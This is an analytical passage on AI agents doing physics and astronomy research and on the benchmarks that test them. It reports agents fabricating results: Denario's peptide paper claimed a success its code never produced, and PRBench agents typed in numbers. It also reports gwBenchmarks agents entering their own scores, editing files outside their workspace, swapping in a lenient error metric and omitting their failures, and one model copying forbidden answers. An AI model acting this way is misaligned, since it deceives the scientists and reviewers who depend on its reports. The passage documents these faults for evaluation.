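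The sign of b therefore settles the question, but b first appears at the third level of approximation, known as three loops, and nobody had completed the calculation. According to *Claude решил задачу по физике чёрных дыр* (2026), a Russian news report, Claude found

b = −1.481 × 10⁻³ λ²

where λ is the strength of the force. The transition is abrupt at weak coupling too. The calculation also gave an unstable state between the bound and released ones, which matches a small, unstable black hole in the gravitational picture. It doesn't prove that the transition stays abrupt at every strength in between.

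Several copies of Claude worked on separate parts of the calculation while another coordinated them. They compared results from independent programs and methods with each other, and with exact solutions and published calculations for special cases. One set of coefficients came from a single method. The researchers estimate that any error in those coefficients would be too small to change the sign of b, and the main conclusion depends only on that sign.

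The two accounts differ on who did the work. Help Net Security reports Anthropic's statement that Fable 5.2 completed the calculation largely on its own. The Russian report credits an internal research model, and says a physicist set the problem and then checked known special cases. The result is a preprint that independent experts have not reviewed. Anthropic was releasing the model at the time, so it had a commercial reason to publicise the result. The evidence is more detailed than for many such announcements, but it lacks a record of failed attempts and human corrections like the one Schwartz provided.

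### Long calculations and missing methods

The successful calculations were long, but physicists already knew what to calculate and roughly how. Schwartz had the 2022 paper as a template, and work since 2003 had reduced the black-hole transition problem to finding the sign of one coefficient. Agents suit such work because they can carry out thousands of steps without tiring. Garraffo's models had no method for reaching an exact solution, and nobody could give them one.

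The closest earlier calculation is the most useful guide to a new one, but parts of it may not apply. Schwartz's project went wrong by reusing jet functions that were correct for thrust but not for the new quantity. The agent in Nguyen's project had made a similar mistake when it copied a simpler part of CLASS-PT. A physicist who gives an agent a template can ask it to list everything it plans to reuse and to rederive whatever depends on the quantity being calculated.

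The cases also differed in their intermediate checks. The weak-coupling calculation had exact results for special cases to check against, and Schwartz had the known logarithms and a simulation. The researchers could therefore catch some errors before the end, but only those that changed the numbers they compared. The missing ln 3 terms did not affect the comparison, and the false appendix agreed with a condition that already contained the error.

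These few cases can't be used to estimate a success rate, because companies and researchers are more likely to publish a solved problem than a failed attempt. Garraffo's case is useful partly because she reported a failure. Running her problem on a current model would be a good test of whether agents can now find a method, not only apply one, because the answer could be checked quickly against her numerical solution and the equations.

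## Producing a whole paper and getting it published

Some research pipelines, such as Denario, carry out all the tasks described so far in sequence and then write a manuscript. The user writes a text file describing a dataset, including its columns, units and file locations, and Denario can turn this into a formatted paper with figures and citations.

### Six stages

Villaescusa-Navarro and colleagues built Denario from six modules that pass text files to one another. A scientist can run any module alone or replace a file with one of their own. The table gives the typical model fees and running times the team reports for the more thorough version of each stage.

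| Stage | What the agents do | Fees and time |
|---|---|---|
| Idea | One agent proposes five ideas, another criticises them, and they narrow the list to one | $1, 4 minutes |
| Literature | Search for earlier papers and report whether the idea is new | Not stated |
| Method | Write a plan of about 500 words | $0.50, 4 minutes |
| Analysis | Write and run code, make plots and describe the results | $2, 30 minutes for a small dataset |
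| Writing | Draft each section, write captions and add citations | Not stated |
| Review | Read images of the finished pages and give a score from 0 to 9 | Not stated |

CMBAgent does the analysis, using the planning and coding agents described in the first section. Its plans usually have three to eight steps. If a software package is missing, another agent installs it. If the code fails too often, the session ends. In the last step, a "researcher" agent writes a report of about 2,000 words on the results. It can't open the files that the coding agents saved, so it can use only what their code printed on the screen. The writing agents receive this report and the plots, but not the code.

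CMBAgent also follows its plan to the end, even if an early result should change the later steps. Villaescusa-Navarro and colleagues acknowledge that research doesn't work this way and want to make the plan adaptive.

Denario's literature stage is biased towards judging ideas new. If a set number of searches finds no relevant paper, the module concludes that the idea is new, so a poor search can make an old idea look new. The developers leave the final judgment to a person. Once the text is finished, an agent sends it to the search service Perplexity, which finds papers to cite for its sentences. These papers are usually relevant but often not the best choice, and the developers say an expert can recognise a Denario paper from its citations alone.

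### What experts thought of the papers

Villaescusa-Navarro and colleagues gave each of 13 Denario papers to a member of their own team who knew the field. The experts scored them from 0 to 10, with 5 for a "normal" paper. Three papers scored below 5 and most scored above it, with some getting 8 or 9.

The people who gave these scores had helped build or test the system, and they knew that a machine had written the papers. The 13 papers were also selected from a larger number. Denario wrote four manuscripts about one malaria dataset, for example, but the set includes only one of them, and it omits the two worst failures the team describes. The scores therefore can't show what share of runs produces an interesting paper.

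The experts' comments on the papers about space are more informative.

| Data | Main result | Expert's view |
|---|---|---|
| More than 35,000 asteroids | Stony asteroids give way to carbon-rich ones farther from the Sun | Sound, but already known |
| Five models' estimates for the black hole merger GW231123 | Three models agree, and the other two differ from them and from each other | Like an undergraduate project, and not ready for a journal |
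| Simulation of a red supergiant losing gas to a companion star | Convection strongly affects the flow of gas | Good analysis without links to the literature; one figure was blank until a person changed the code |
| Simulated galaxies and their black holes | Supernovae have most influence on the relation between black hole mass and stellar mass in small galaxies, and black holes themselves in large ones | New for these simulations, and worth weeks or months of a student's time |
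| Merger trees, which record how clumps of dark matter combined | Two cosmological parameters can be recovered accurately | Original, and possibly publishable after improvements |

People contributed more to the better papers than the term "end-to-end" suggests. The team found the methods in the first version of the galaxy paper too simple, so they asked for more sophisticated ones and ran Denario again. For the merger trees, they told Denario to use a compression technique from quantum physics. In a study of self-assembling peptides (short chains of amino acids), Denario produced standard analyses until the user supplied hypotheses and suggested treating the clusters as networks.

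The merger-tree paper was also evaluated outside the team. Agents4Science 2025, a conference with AI systems as main authors and reviewers, accepted it with the maximum score. Of about 250 submissions, the conference accepted 48, five of which were entirely AI-generated. But according to the paper's own results, the quantum-inspired method made the paper more original but did slightly worse than a simple regression on overall properties of each tree.

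In a stronger test, an expert read one of the astrophysics papers and, without seeing Denario's code, wrote new code to reproduce its figures and claims. The expert found very similar correlations, which supports that paper, but the team does not report testing the other 12 this way.

In September 2025, a guest speaker at New York University left Denario running during his talk, and its papers appeared on the screen behind him. Sokol reports that some were obviously goofy and others plausible. The speaker told an audience of mostly graduate students that nobody needs graduate students any more. One of the students, Matthew Daunt, thought even the most impressive papers didn't look very useful to science.

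### Why good text and figures prove little

As the first section described, Denario sometimes invents data when it can't read a file. Villaescusa-Navarro and colleagues also disclose a worse case. They asked Denario for the structures of cyclic (ring-shaped) peptides, and its coding agents failed several times to get the geometry right. Denario then wrote a paper that reported success and included plots of the results. When the team looked for the structures, they couldn't find them, and the code lacked the numerical solver the method needed. The only hint in the text was a vague section about the solver.

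The team suspects that the writing agent relied on what its model had learned about the problem in training instead of on the failed calculations. They saw this only once, but they checked only some of the papers exhaustively, so there may be other cases.

In some of the malaria manuscripts, Denario reported consulting PlasmoDB, an online database that required web access and a personal account. The team isn't sure Denario could have consulted it, and if it didn't, the claim was fabricated.

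Another paper is about the wrong variable. The dataset contained solutions to Burgers' equation, a simple model of fluid flow, for 25 values of the viscosity. The prompt described the data correctly in one place but said elsewhere that the viscosity was fixed and the starting conditions varied. Denario wrote the whole paper about starting conditions. Villaescusa-Navarro and colleagues blame their misleading prompt and consider Denario robust for following it. But a careful student would have noticed the contradiction and asked which statement was correct.

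Good writing used to be better evidence that a paper was sound, because it took time and some knowledge of the field. Suppose that half of all submissions are sound, and that 90% of the sound ones but only 30% of the unsound ones read well. A paper that reads well then has a 75% chance of being sound. If language models make 90% of the unsound ones read well too, that chance falls to 50%, the same as for any submission.

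A figure can also hide a mistake in the analysis. The merger-tree dataset held 1,000 trees, 25 from each simulated universe. If an analysis divides the trees at random into a training set and a test set, almost every universe will have trees in both. A model could then score well by recognising universes from its training set, and the plot of predicted against true values would look excellent. To rule this out, a reader has to check the code that divides the trees. Denario's review module works from the finished pages, so it can't check the code. It can point out gaps in an argument, but for the peptide paper it would have had only the vague section to work from.

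### Other end-to-end systems

Unlike Denario, which follows one plan, the AI Cosmologist tries many. It is designed for machine-learning tasks that have a numerical score, such as sorting galaxies by shape or estimating cosmological parameters (Moss, 2025, *The AI Cosmologist I*). It writes a program for each of several approaches, repairs any that crash and ranks the results. A "synthesis" agent then combines features of the best approaches and looks for untried kinds of approach. After several such rounds, if the results are promising, other agents search the literature and write a paper.

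Moss claims state-of-the-art performance on both tasks and presents two complete papers as evidence of the system's quality. These are the developer's own judgments, as they were for Denario. A score is firmer evidence than an opinion of the text, but choosing the best of many attempts inflates it. One goal Moss suggests giving the system is to minimize the error on the test data. If 20 approaches are equally good and each score has an independent random error of one percentage point, the winner will look about 1.9 points better than it is, on average. An unbiased final score requires data that played no part in the choice.

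*Beyond AI as Assistants* describes a more recent system, CosmoEvolve, which uses several agents to imitate a research laboratory. In a preliminary demonstration from May 2026, it explored maps of the microwave background from the Atacama Cosmology Telescope and found patterns that vary with angular scale. Experts still have to interpret these patterns using the telescope team's full analysis, so the demonstration doesn't show whether they mean anything.

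Outside evaluation is easier to find in computer science. The developers of The AI Scientist, a similar pipeline for machine-learning research, submitted three of its papers to a conference workshop in 2025 with the organizers' permission. Scientific American reports that the workshop accepted one and that the developers withdrew all three. In 2026 a journal also evaluated an astronomy pipeline's work, but the author had not told the editors enough about how he produced it.

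### A manuscript from Chennai

In April 2026, a man who described himself as a 20-year-old working alone in Chennai, India, wrote in a blog post that he had built a pipeline that conceived, carried out and wrote up a study of a distant radio source. According to the post, which Sokol summarises, a journal of the American Astronomical Society (AAS) accepted the paper in March but later rejected it because he had not disclosed the nature of his AI use. Sokol does not give the journal's version.

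The manuscript *Discovery of Bimodal Drift Rate Structure in FRB 20240114A* (Arron, 2026) is about fast radio bursts, very short flashes of radio waves, from a source that produces them repeatedly. In some bursts the frequency rises with time. Arron grouped 233 of these with a clustering program and found 45 whose frequency rose 2.5 times as fast as in the others. In the abstract, Arron proposes two separate regions of emission around the source and describes the statistical methods, but does not mention an AI agent.

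The abstract looks rigorous. Its main test compares a fit with one bell curve to a fit with two, using the Bayesian information criterion:

BIC = k ln n − 2 ln L

Here k is the number of adjustable parameters, n is the number of data points and L measures how well the curve fits. The formula gives a lower value for a better model. Two bell curves need three more parameters than one, which adds 3 ln 233, or about 16, to the value. Arron found that two curves were still better by 296.6, and by 19.9 in a subset of simpler bursts. Differences above 10 usually count as very strong evidence.

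But this shows only that a single bell curve describes the data poorly. Two bell curves can also fit one lopsided population much better than a single curve does. The abstract also reports a gap of 11.3σ, but what that number means depends on how the groups were formed. If someone draws 233 values from a single bell curve and separates the 45 highest, the averages of the two groups will differ by about 20 standard errors, even though all the values came from one population. A referee would need to know whether the program used the drift rates to form the groups. None of this proves Arron's result wrong, and the abstract calls for observations of other sources before anyone accepts two regions.

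The journal's reversal was about disclosure, so it isn't evidence of an error either. A copy of the preprint's listing now marks *Discovery of Bimodal Drift Rate Structure in FRB 20240114A* as withdrawn.

### More papers, fewer reviewers

Ethan Vishniac, editor-in-chief of the AAS journals, told Sokol that submissions have surged since language models became popular and that reviewers are harder to find. The increase from established astronomers has mostly levelled off, but submissions from outside the known community are still rising. AAS editors have traditionally sent every author a personal response, and some of the correspondence is now so "weird" that Vishniac suspects he is writing to agents. He gave no figures in the article for the size of these changes.

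This is hard to stop because producing a paper takes little money or time. The three Denario stages with stated fees cost about $3.50 per paper in total and take roughly 40 minutes for a small dataset. A referee can spend longer than that on a first reading. Villaescusa-Navarro and colleagues themselves warn that such tools could overwhelm journals with low-quality papers, because academic careers reward long publication lists.

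arXiv has a similar problem. Its scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, told CERN Courier (2026) that rejection rates have climbed and that the number of submissions held back for review has climbed faster. This puts a "major strain" on staff and volunteer moderators.

### What journals and arXiv require

The present AAS rules are in AAS's *Author Guidelines for Use of AI and LLMs in Manuscript Preparation*. AAS first posted them on 9 September 2026, about six months after the Chennai paper's acceptance, so they can't be the rules that its author broke. They require the following:

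- **Authorship.** An AI system can't be an author, because it can't take responsibility for the content.
- **Disclosure.** Authors must state at submission whether they used a language model to prepare the manuscript, which one, and for what.
- **Supervision.** A model may not write any part of a manuscript unsupervised. An author may turn an outline into sentences with ChatGPT, then check and edit them. Pasting in an introduction without reading it is forbidden even if the author discloses it.
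- **Responsibility.** Authors answer for every figure, number and reference. AAS treats undisclosed use, or AI output presented as data from another source, as fraudulent misrepresentation. It can retract the paper and ban the author.

The guidelines cover AI use only in the manuscript, not in data analysis or coding, although AAS expects authors to be open about their research tools. An author who submitted Denario's text unread would break the guidelines. If the author checked and corrected the text and disclosed the use of AI, the paper could comply even if CMBAgent had done the whole analysis. The journal's referees would then have to find any silent errors in the code.

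arXiv's one-year ban, mentioned in the section on literature searches, has a less formal origin. Tay notes that Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section, announced it in a thread on X. His wording, which FlowingData (2026) reproduces, makes authors responsible for everything in a paper however they produced it. After the ban, they may post only papers that a reputable peer-reviewed venue has already accepted. Sigurðsson later described a milder version to CERN Courier. A suspended author can ask for reinstatement, arXiv asks for peer-reviewed work only in some cases, and it usually lifts that condition after three papers.

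arXiv normally holds all co-authors responsible, provided they agreed to be listed. For a collaboration of thousands, it would leave the main punishment to the collaboration. The ban can also close off a journal. The Open Journal of Astrophysics publishes papers through arXiv, so telescoper.blog points out that banned authors couldn't publish there during that year either.

An author can remove invented references and a model's leftover comments in an afternoon without improving the analysis, and Denario's cyclic peptide paper might well have passed. Research-integrity experts quoted in Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) welcomed the ban but doubted that anyone could enforce it at scale.

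### Who should get in

There is a good case for making it easier to enter the field. Much astronomical data is public, and an agent can supply programming skills that people used to learn at a university. Someone without a supervisor or a grant can now attempt a real analysis, as in the amateur planet searches. Language models also help people who don't write English well, and the AAS rules allow translation if somebody checks it. During a discussion in Garraffo's office, astronomers disagreed about whether this makes science more democratic, since it also makes researchers dependent on subscriptions sold by some of the world's richest companies.

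The argument for stricter gatekeeping is that reviewers are scarce, and every weak paper takes time that a referee could have spent on a better one, including one by an outsider. Vishniac fears that low-quality papers "can strangle the system" and sees "pretty much arbitrary gatekeeping" as the only solution. arXiv has already moved in that direction by requiring first-time contributors to get an endorsement from an established author, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East.

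An endorsement is easy to check, but getting one depends on whom the author knows, so it is a much higher barrier for someone working alone in Chennai than for a student at Harvard. Requiring one also doesn't stop careless papers from established astronomers, who contributed to the surge too.

Journals could instead require every author to submit code that reproduces the main figures from the original data, and run it automatically before looking for a referee. This would add little work for an honest outsider, because Denario and similar systems save their code anyway. The check wouldn't catch a badly chosen statistical test, and some datasets are too large for the analysis to be rerun. But it should stop a paper like the one on cyclic peptides, whose code had no solver to run.

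## Testing agents on published results

In a reproduction test, an agent gets a published paper and its data, but not the code, and has to write its own analysis and obtain the paper's result. This is harder than rerunning the code submitted with the paper, which shows whether that code produces the figures. Because the tester already knows the result, a program can grade many attempts without an expert reading each one.

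### What a matching number can show

Asking an agent to reproduce a published result tests whether it can carry out a described method correctly. It doesn't test the earlier work of finding a question that the data could answer, which probably included trying methods that failed. A high score therefore supports giving an agent a well-defined analysis, but not letting it decide which analysis is worth doing.

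A correct number can also come from the model's training data, which testers call contamination. If the agent's number differs from the published one, the agent may not be at fault. The paper may describe its method too loosely for anyone to repeat it, or the published value may be wrong, which remains possible for the polarization of Cygnus X-1.

The paper itself usually contains the answer, so some benchmarks remove the numbers. *PaperBenchX* (2026), which covers 12 research areas, leaves them visible but reruns the agent's code from a clean start and grades the output. Rerunning the code exposes a result that it never calculated, but not necessarily a parameter tuned to the published value, like the factor α in Nguyen's project. In *Towards AI-Agent-Accelerated Research in High-Energy Physics* (2026), a case study of one particle-physics analysis, the agent was explicitly told not to tune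 its work to the published numbers, which works only if the agent obeys.

### ReplicationBench

*ReplicationBench* (Ye, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) is the main test of this kind for astrophysics. It divides 20 peer-reviewed papers into 111 tasks, most written by an author of the relevant paper. Each paper had to have complete data and several numerical results, and its main calculations had to run in under six hours on a workstation with one graphics processor. These conditions are favourable, since many papers have no author available to supply missing data or explain a step.

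The tasks would take an expert from a few minutes (level 1) to several weeks (level 9). The second example comes from an extension described below.

| Task | Level | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Count the stars in a catalogue from the Gaia satellite that have precise distances and measured radial velocities and lie within 250 parsecs of the Sun, measured along the Galactic plane | 1 | 864,268 |
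| Locate three peaks in the distribution of black hole masses, with a 90% range for each | 4 | Peaks at 9.9, 19.0 and 33.0 solar masses, plus their ranges |
| Rebuild the gravity solver of a cosmological simulation and compare its forces with a precise reference | 9 | Median error of 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ |

Each number has a tolerance to allow for random sampling and rounding. An agent gets credit for a task only if every number is within its tolerance. The second example asks for nine numbers, so an agent with an independent 90% chance of getting each one right would pass only 39% of the time.

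A language model replaced the relevant numbers in each manuscript with blanks, and Ye and colleagues removed the figures, to keep the agents from copying the results. The agents could run code for up to six hours. In the table, "best attempt" means that a model was scored on its most successful try. The last two columns come from separate experiments. In one, the models had to guess without running code, and in the other, the numbers stayed in the manuscript.

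| Model | Average | Best attempt | Guessing only | Numbers left in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 22% | 39% | 5% | 19% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 19% | 36% | 5% | 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 19% | 33% | 8% | 46% |
| GPT-5 | 18% | 28% | 2% | 16% |
| o3 | 16% | 31% | 8% | 24% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 15% | 33% | 6% | 22% |
| o4-mini | 14% | 22% | 8% | 23% |

These scores are from the second version of the paper, whose abstract still says that the best models score under 20%. Sonnet 4.5 completed 88% of the tasks, so most of its failures were wrong answers rather than missing ones. Its best attempts were much better than its average, which would help a scientist who could recognise them, but a new problem has no answer key to check them against.

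Ye and colleagues conclude that leakage is not a concern, though they warn that the guessing rate is not a strict upper limit. Their conclusion is reasonable for GPT-5, which could guess only about 2% of the answers, but less convincing for o3 and o4-mini, whose guessing rates were about half their scores.

Sonnet 3.7's score rose from 19% to 46% when the numbers were left in the paper, although the prompt forbade using them as answers. Copying often followed several failed attempts at the calculation. GPT-5 and the two newer Claude models did not improve. Each model was run only once in this comparison, but Sonnet 3.7's gain is too large to attribute to ordinary variation.

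### What experts saw in the runs

Ten researchers who wrote the original papers read runs by Sonnet 3.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3. They gave Sonnet 3.7 an average of 4.26 out of 5 for understanding the task and 3.39 for carrying it out. Each researcher read runs on the paper where the agents had scored highest, so the ratings probably overstate the models' ability.

In slides from July 2026, Ciucă, who helped build the benchmark, divides the failures into technical errors (45%), procedural errors (35%) and lack of persistence (20%). The technical errors included programs that ran out of time or memory. One agent made more than ten failed tool calls in a row, including some with no code in them. Agents that lacked persistence gave up early and wrongly blamed the computer or called the task impossible. o3 and o4-mini did this most often, typically stopping after five and two minutes respectively,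 although they were allowed six hours.

Procedural errors are harder to notice. One paper studied gas flowing out of galaxies. Each spectral line has a narrow part from gas in the galaxy and a broad part from the outflow, so the analysis fits two curves to each line. Sonnet 3.7 did this fairly well in the first task. In the next, it wrote new functions that fitted only one curve and recorded that no broad part was present, although it had not looked for one.

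In the last task, the agent calculated how much gas was flowing out. It took the gas's brightness and speed from the two-curve fit but the density and dust correction from the one-curve fit, so the result mixed properties of two different bodies of gas. The code ran normally, and a reader who saw only the label "no broad part" would have taken it for a measurement.

### Scores from 2025

The same team built an extension, ReplicationBench-Plus, to test a way of making tasks with less human work. They chose 11 papers with complete published workflows. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the tasks, and experts reviewed them and kept 58. GPT-5 scored highest, at 25%, followed by o3 at 23%. Each model had one run, and scores can vary by about five percentage points between runs, so the ranking is unreliable.

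All these models date from 2025, and the agents had only simple tools and no web access. Ciucă's slides still show only those models and the older GPT-4o. The scores therefore don't show what agents can do in late 2026. Testing a current model would be worthwhile, but the tasks have been public since 2025, so the test would need a new guessing experiment first. In *PRBench* (2026), a benchmark of 30 tasks from across physics, the best system scored 34%.

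### Eight problems in gravitational-wave astronomy

*gwBenchmarks* (Islam, Wadekar and Zhou, 2026) tested newer models on a different kind of work. When two black holes merge, they send out gravitational waves. Astronomers find and interpret these signals by comparing detector data with predicted waveforms. The most accurate predictions require solving Einstein's equations on a supercomputer, so astronomers also build fast approximations. The agents had to build such approximations and related tools, and a separate program checked them against reference results.

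For waveforms, the program calculated the mismatch between the agent's version h₁ and the reference h₂:

mismatch = 1 − max [⟨h₁, h₂⟩ / √(⟨h₁, h₁⟩⟨h₂, h₂⟩)]

The product ⟨h₁, h₂⟩ measures how well the two signals line up, giving less weight to frequencies where the detector is noisy. "Max" means the program first shifts the signals in time and phase to find the best match. Two waveforms with the same shape have a mismatch of 0.

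The table gives the best median among submissions that followed the rules. "Error" means a relative or normalized error as defined for each task.

| Task | Best median | Accuracy needed, or a comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Waveforms of black hole pairs whose orbits wobble | Mismatch 0.080 (Opus 4.8) | About 30 times the target |
| Recoil speed of the merged black hole | Error 0.0004 (GPT-5.2) | Several other agents were near 0.03 |
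| Motion along elongated orbits | Error 0.007 (Sonnet 4.6) | Most agents were between 0.007 and 0.02 |
| Frequencies at which a new black hole "rings" | Error about 10⁻¹² (several agents) | 10⁻⁶ needed |
| Where an existing approximation becomes inaccurate | Logarithmic error 0.20 (Kimi K2.6) | Most agents were near 0.43 |
| A waveform written as an explicit formula | Mismatch 0.042 (Opus 4.7) | Still far from the accuracy needed |
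| A small set of templates that matches half of the hidden signals to at least 0.97 | Efficiency 0.43 (Kimi K2.6) | Experts' solution = 1 |
| A waveform that combines recent theoretical results | Mismatch 0.000005 (GPT-5.5) | Opus 4.8 had 0.71 |

A mismatch of 0.08 is far too large for precise work. A search using such waveforms would lose 8% of the signal strength and detect sources only 92% as far away, so it would cover 22% less volume. The efficiency of 0.43 means Kimi K2.6 needed 2.3 times as many templates as the experts.

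The ringing frequencies were the easiest task, because the agents received about 1,000 closely spaced values for each mode of vibration and only had to fill the gaps. GPT-5.2 found an interesting way to do it. The frequencies change steeply as the black hole's spin χ approaches its maximum of 1, so the agent replaced χ with

x = √(1 − χ²)

Between χ = 0.99 and χ = 0.9999, the spin changes by only 0.01 but x changes by 0.13, so using x spreads out the difficult region. Physicists already knew x from the geometry of rotating black holes, but the instructions had not suggested it. Using x made little difference to the score because ordinary interpolation was already accurate enough.

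The last task in the table protects best against contamination. The agents had to combine published formulas into a waveform that nobody had derived in that form, so they could not recall the answer. GPT-5.5, Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro all achieved a mismatch of at most 0.000005, while other agents made physics errors, such as a wrong phase. The agents were given the formulas, so the test does not show that they would know which ones to look for.

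### Invalid successes

The agents also scored themselves, but unreliably. Islam and colleagues found the problems by inspecting the submitted files and running the results through a scoring program that the agents could not change.

- Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted dummy models for four tasks and typed their error scores directly into the files, which is fabrication.
- A model called Hy3 Preview Free submitted placeholder outputs, and Gemini 2.5 Pro changed files outside its permitted workspace. Islam and colleagues excluded both, which left 13 of the 15 configurations.
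- Opus 4.7 checked its waveform model on 20 of the 200 validation cases, and GPT-5.4 Mini checked its own on 64.
- Opus 4.8 had the lowest mismatch for the explicit formula, 0.018, but its "formula" used a prohibited representation learned from data.
- Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.3 Codex replaced the required error measure with a more forgiving one on the recoil or validity task.

The replacement measure averaged the absolute errors, while the required one, the root-mean-square error, averaged their squares and took the square root. Suppose nine predictions are off by 10 km/s and one by 100 km/s. The average absolute error is 19 km/s, but the root-mean-square error is 33 km/s. The substitution hides rare large errors, which matter for recoil because a few black holes are thrown out at thousands of kilometres per second.

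Islam and colleagues reject a dummy model but score a working one, even if its agent tested it badly. For example, they scored Opus 4.7's waveform model, which the agent had only partly checked and which had a mismatch of 0.165 on the full set. The agents rarely wrote about their own failures. In nine of the 13 configurations, the change logs contained none of 21 phrases that would indicate a negative result, although some logs ran to thousands of words.

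The ranking of the models is less reliable than the list of faults. The agents had unequal computing time, and some ran inside a program that could restart them when they tried to stop. The results may also not be independent. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.3 Codex have identical medians, to four digits, on four tasks, and so do Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 Mini. Five agents used the same standard interpolation for the ringing frequencies, which explains the match there. The identical median mismatch of 0.3550 for two agents' explicit waveform formulas is harder to explain if the agents wrote them separately. If some agents reused code, the benchmark contains fewer than 13 separate attempts.

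### Twelve values from one paper

A benchmark with a fixed answer assumes that following the paper's method produces that answer. Wang, Qi and colleagues (2026) examined this assumption with 14 astronomy studies in *Reconstructing Implicit Scientific Knowledge*. In their main case, agents tried to reproduce a 2022 paper by Rix and colleagues on old stars with few heavy elements near the centre of the Milky Way. The paper gives the spread of these stars' distances from the centre as about 2.7 kiloparsecs (nearly 9,000 light years).

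Every run reproduced the main result, that such stars gather towards the centre, but the numbers didn't match. The stated selection rules gave nearly 30,000 stars, while the paper's sample had about 18,000 to 20,000. Wang and colleagues identified three choices they thought the paper left open: which stars to include (three options), whether to leave out the region near the Galactic plane, and whether to correct the measured distances. They ran all 12 combinations without using the published value to guide the choice.

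The 12 combinations gave results from 2.16 to 3.53 kiloparsecs. Only one, which included the whole sky and corrected the distances, gave about 2.70. An agent that picked a combination at random would have had a 1 in 12 chance of matching the paper without understanding why those choices were right. Two errors can also cancel, for example if the wrong sample lowers the value and a missing correction raises it. Even the matching combination might differ from what Rix and colleagues did. A grader who sees only "2.70" can't tell whether any of these things happened.

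A mismatch is just as hard to interpret, because an agent could choose a reasonable sample, calculate everything correctly and still get a value that the benchmark marks wrong. It would have been better to compare the number of stars first, because the counts already disagreed before the agents calculated any distances.

But the paper was less ambiguous than the 12 combinations make it look. Its distances come from parallax, the small shift in a star's apparent position as Earth orbits the Sun, and the Gaia satellite's parallaxes are slightly too small. Rix and colleagues gave a correction of +0.02 milliarcseconds. For a star with a measured parallax of 0.105 milliarcseconds, this changes the distance from 9.5 to 8.0 kiloparsecs, roughly the distance of the Galactic centre. The agents had read the number but had not connected it with the later calculation, so the six combinations without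 the correction are more the agents' mistake than a gap in the paper. The other six come from the choices of sample and sky region.

Wang and colleagues also checked 13 papers from *Nature* and found that 11 left at least one choice open. A single unspecified setting was enough to count, and the team measured the effect of such choices only for the paper by Rix and colleagues, so the 11 papers aren't necessarily wrong and their results might not change much. Some gaps are real, such as missing details of the stopping rule for a fit to two very distant galaxies. Others may come from the software that extracted the text, such as the number "1,0243", which is probably 1,024³ with the superscript lost. An astronomer could check this by looking at the original page.

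The study has the same fault it describes, because it still has placeholders where the models' names and settings should be. Readers therefore can't tell from the paper whether a current model would have missed the correction.

### Two views from particle physics

Two particle physics papers appear to reach opposite conclusions about AI agents. Faroughy, Pang and colleagues (2026) report in *Collider-Bench* that no agent reliably beats a physicist working with an agent. Moreno, Bright-Thonney and colleagues (2026) claim in their title that *AI Agents Can Already Autonomously Perform Experimental High Energy Physics*.

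Faroughy and colleagues set ten tasks from four searches for new particles at the Large Hadron Collider. The agent has to simulate how a hypothetical particle would appear in the detector, apply the paper's selection rules and predict the number of events in each bin of a histogram. The papers leave out details, and the public software only approximates what the experiment used. A physicist working with an agent first solved every task with the same tools, so a solution was possible. The score is the distance between the predicted counts ŷ and the reference counts y:

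d = √[Σ(ŷ − y)² / Σy²]

One summary of the results counts a prediction as correct if its distance, d, is below 0.33. A prediction with 30% too many events in every bin would have d = 0.30 and pass. The standard is loose because even an expert using public software can't match the experiment exactly. The published papers may contain the answers, so another language model reads the files and flags numbers that did not come from a completed simulation.

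Moreno and colleagues gave Claude Code with Opus 4.8 real collision data, a short physics goal, and instructions on how such analyses normally proceed and which conventions to follow. The agents chose the events, estimated the background and uncertainties, and wrote a report, while other agents reviewed each stage. A person intervened once, to approve "unblinding", which means looking at the data that could contain the signal. Physicists fix their method before this step so that they can't adjust it towards the result they want.

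Faroughy and colleagues required specific numbers, allowed two and a half hours and repeated each task three times. Moreno and colleagues showed that agents can complete an analysis, but mostly using single, unscored runs. They say that, on a cursory reading by an expert, the reports usually look like a junior graduate student's work. That resemblance is weak evidence that the physics is right. Moreno and colleagues present most of the analyses as demonstrations, not scientific results, and they examined two of them more closely.

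Those two have opposite weaknesses as tests. One is a well-established measurement of Higgs bosons decaying into tau particles, so the agent may have known the expected answer. The other maps the radiation inside jets in data from an older collider, LEP. Nobody had made this measurement with LEP data before, so the agent couldn't have recalled the answer, but there is also no published value to check its result against.

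### The tests compared

The dates refer to the versions described here. Scores in different rows can't be compared, because the tasks and the standards for success differ.

| Study and date | Models | Task | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues, 2025 | Seven models; Sonnet 4.5 best | 111 tasks from 20 astrophysics papers | 22% | Old models, and the tasks are now public |
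| The same study's extension, 2025 | Seven models; GPT-5 best | 58 tasks from 11 papers | 25% | One run per model |
| Faroughy and colleagues, May 2026 | Models from Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek | Ten simulations from four collider papers | No agent reliably beat a physicist working with an agent | Few papers, all from one experiment |
| Moreno and colleagues, June 2026 | Mainly Opus 4.8 | Complete analyses of collider data | Finished reports, no overall score | Mostly single runs, and few results checked closely |
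| Islam and colleagues, September 2026 | 13 scored configurations, including GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 | Eight gravitational-wave problems | From far better than required to 30 times the target error | Unequal computing time, and possibly shared code |
| Wang and colleagues, September 2026 | Not named | 14 astronomy studies | One of 12 variants matched in the main case; 11 of 13 other papers left a choice open | Some gaps may be text-extraction errors |

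## How and when agents fabricate results

In the fabrications that *PRBench* describes, the agent first tried the real calculation. It wrote plausible simulation code, but it crashed, ran too slowly or did not converge. Instead of finding the cause, the agent filled the output files with a simple approximation, a fitted curve or typed-in numbers. The files had the required format, so someone who opened only those files would have had little reason to suspect fabrication.

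One task used a method that finds the lowest-energy state of a chain of quantum particles. The method builds up the chain in a "warmup" stage, then sweeps back and forth along it to improve the solution. The sweeping stage in the agent's code only repeated the warmup, though the code appeared to contain every part of the method. The scripts that drew the figures plotted exponential decay curves with typed-in decay constants instead of using the simulation's results. Several key figures were wrong by orders of magnitude.

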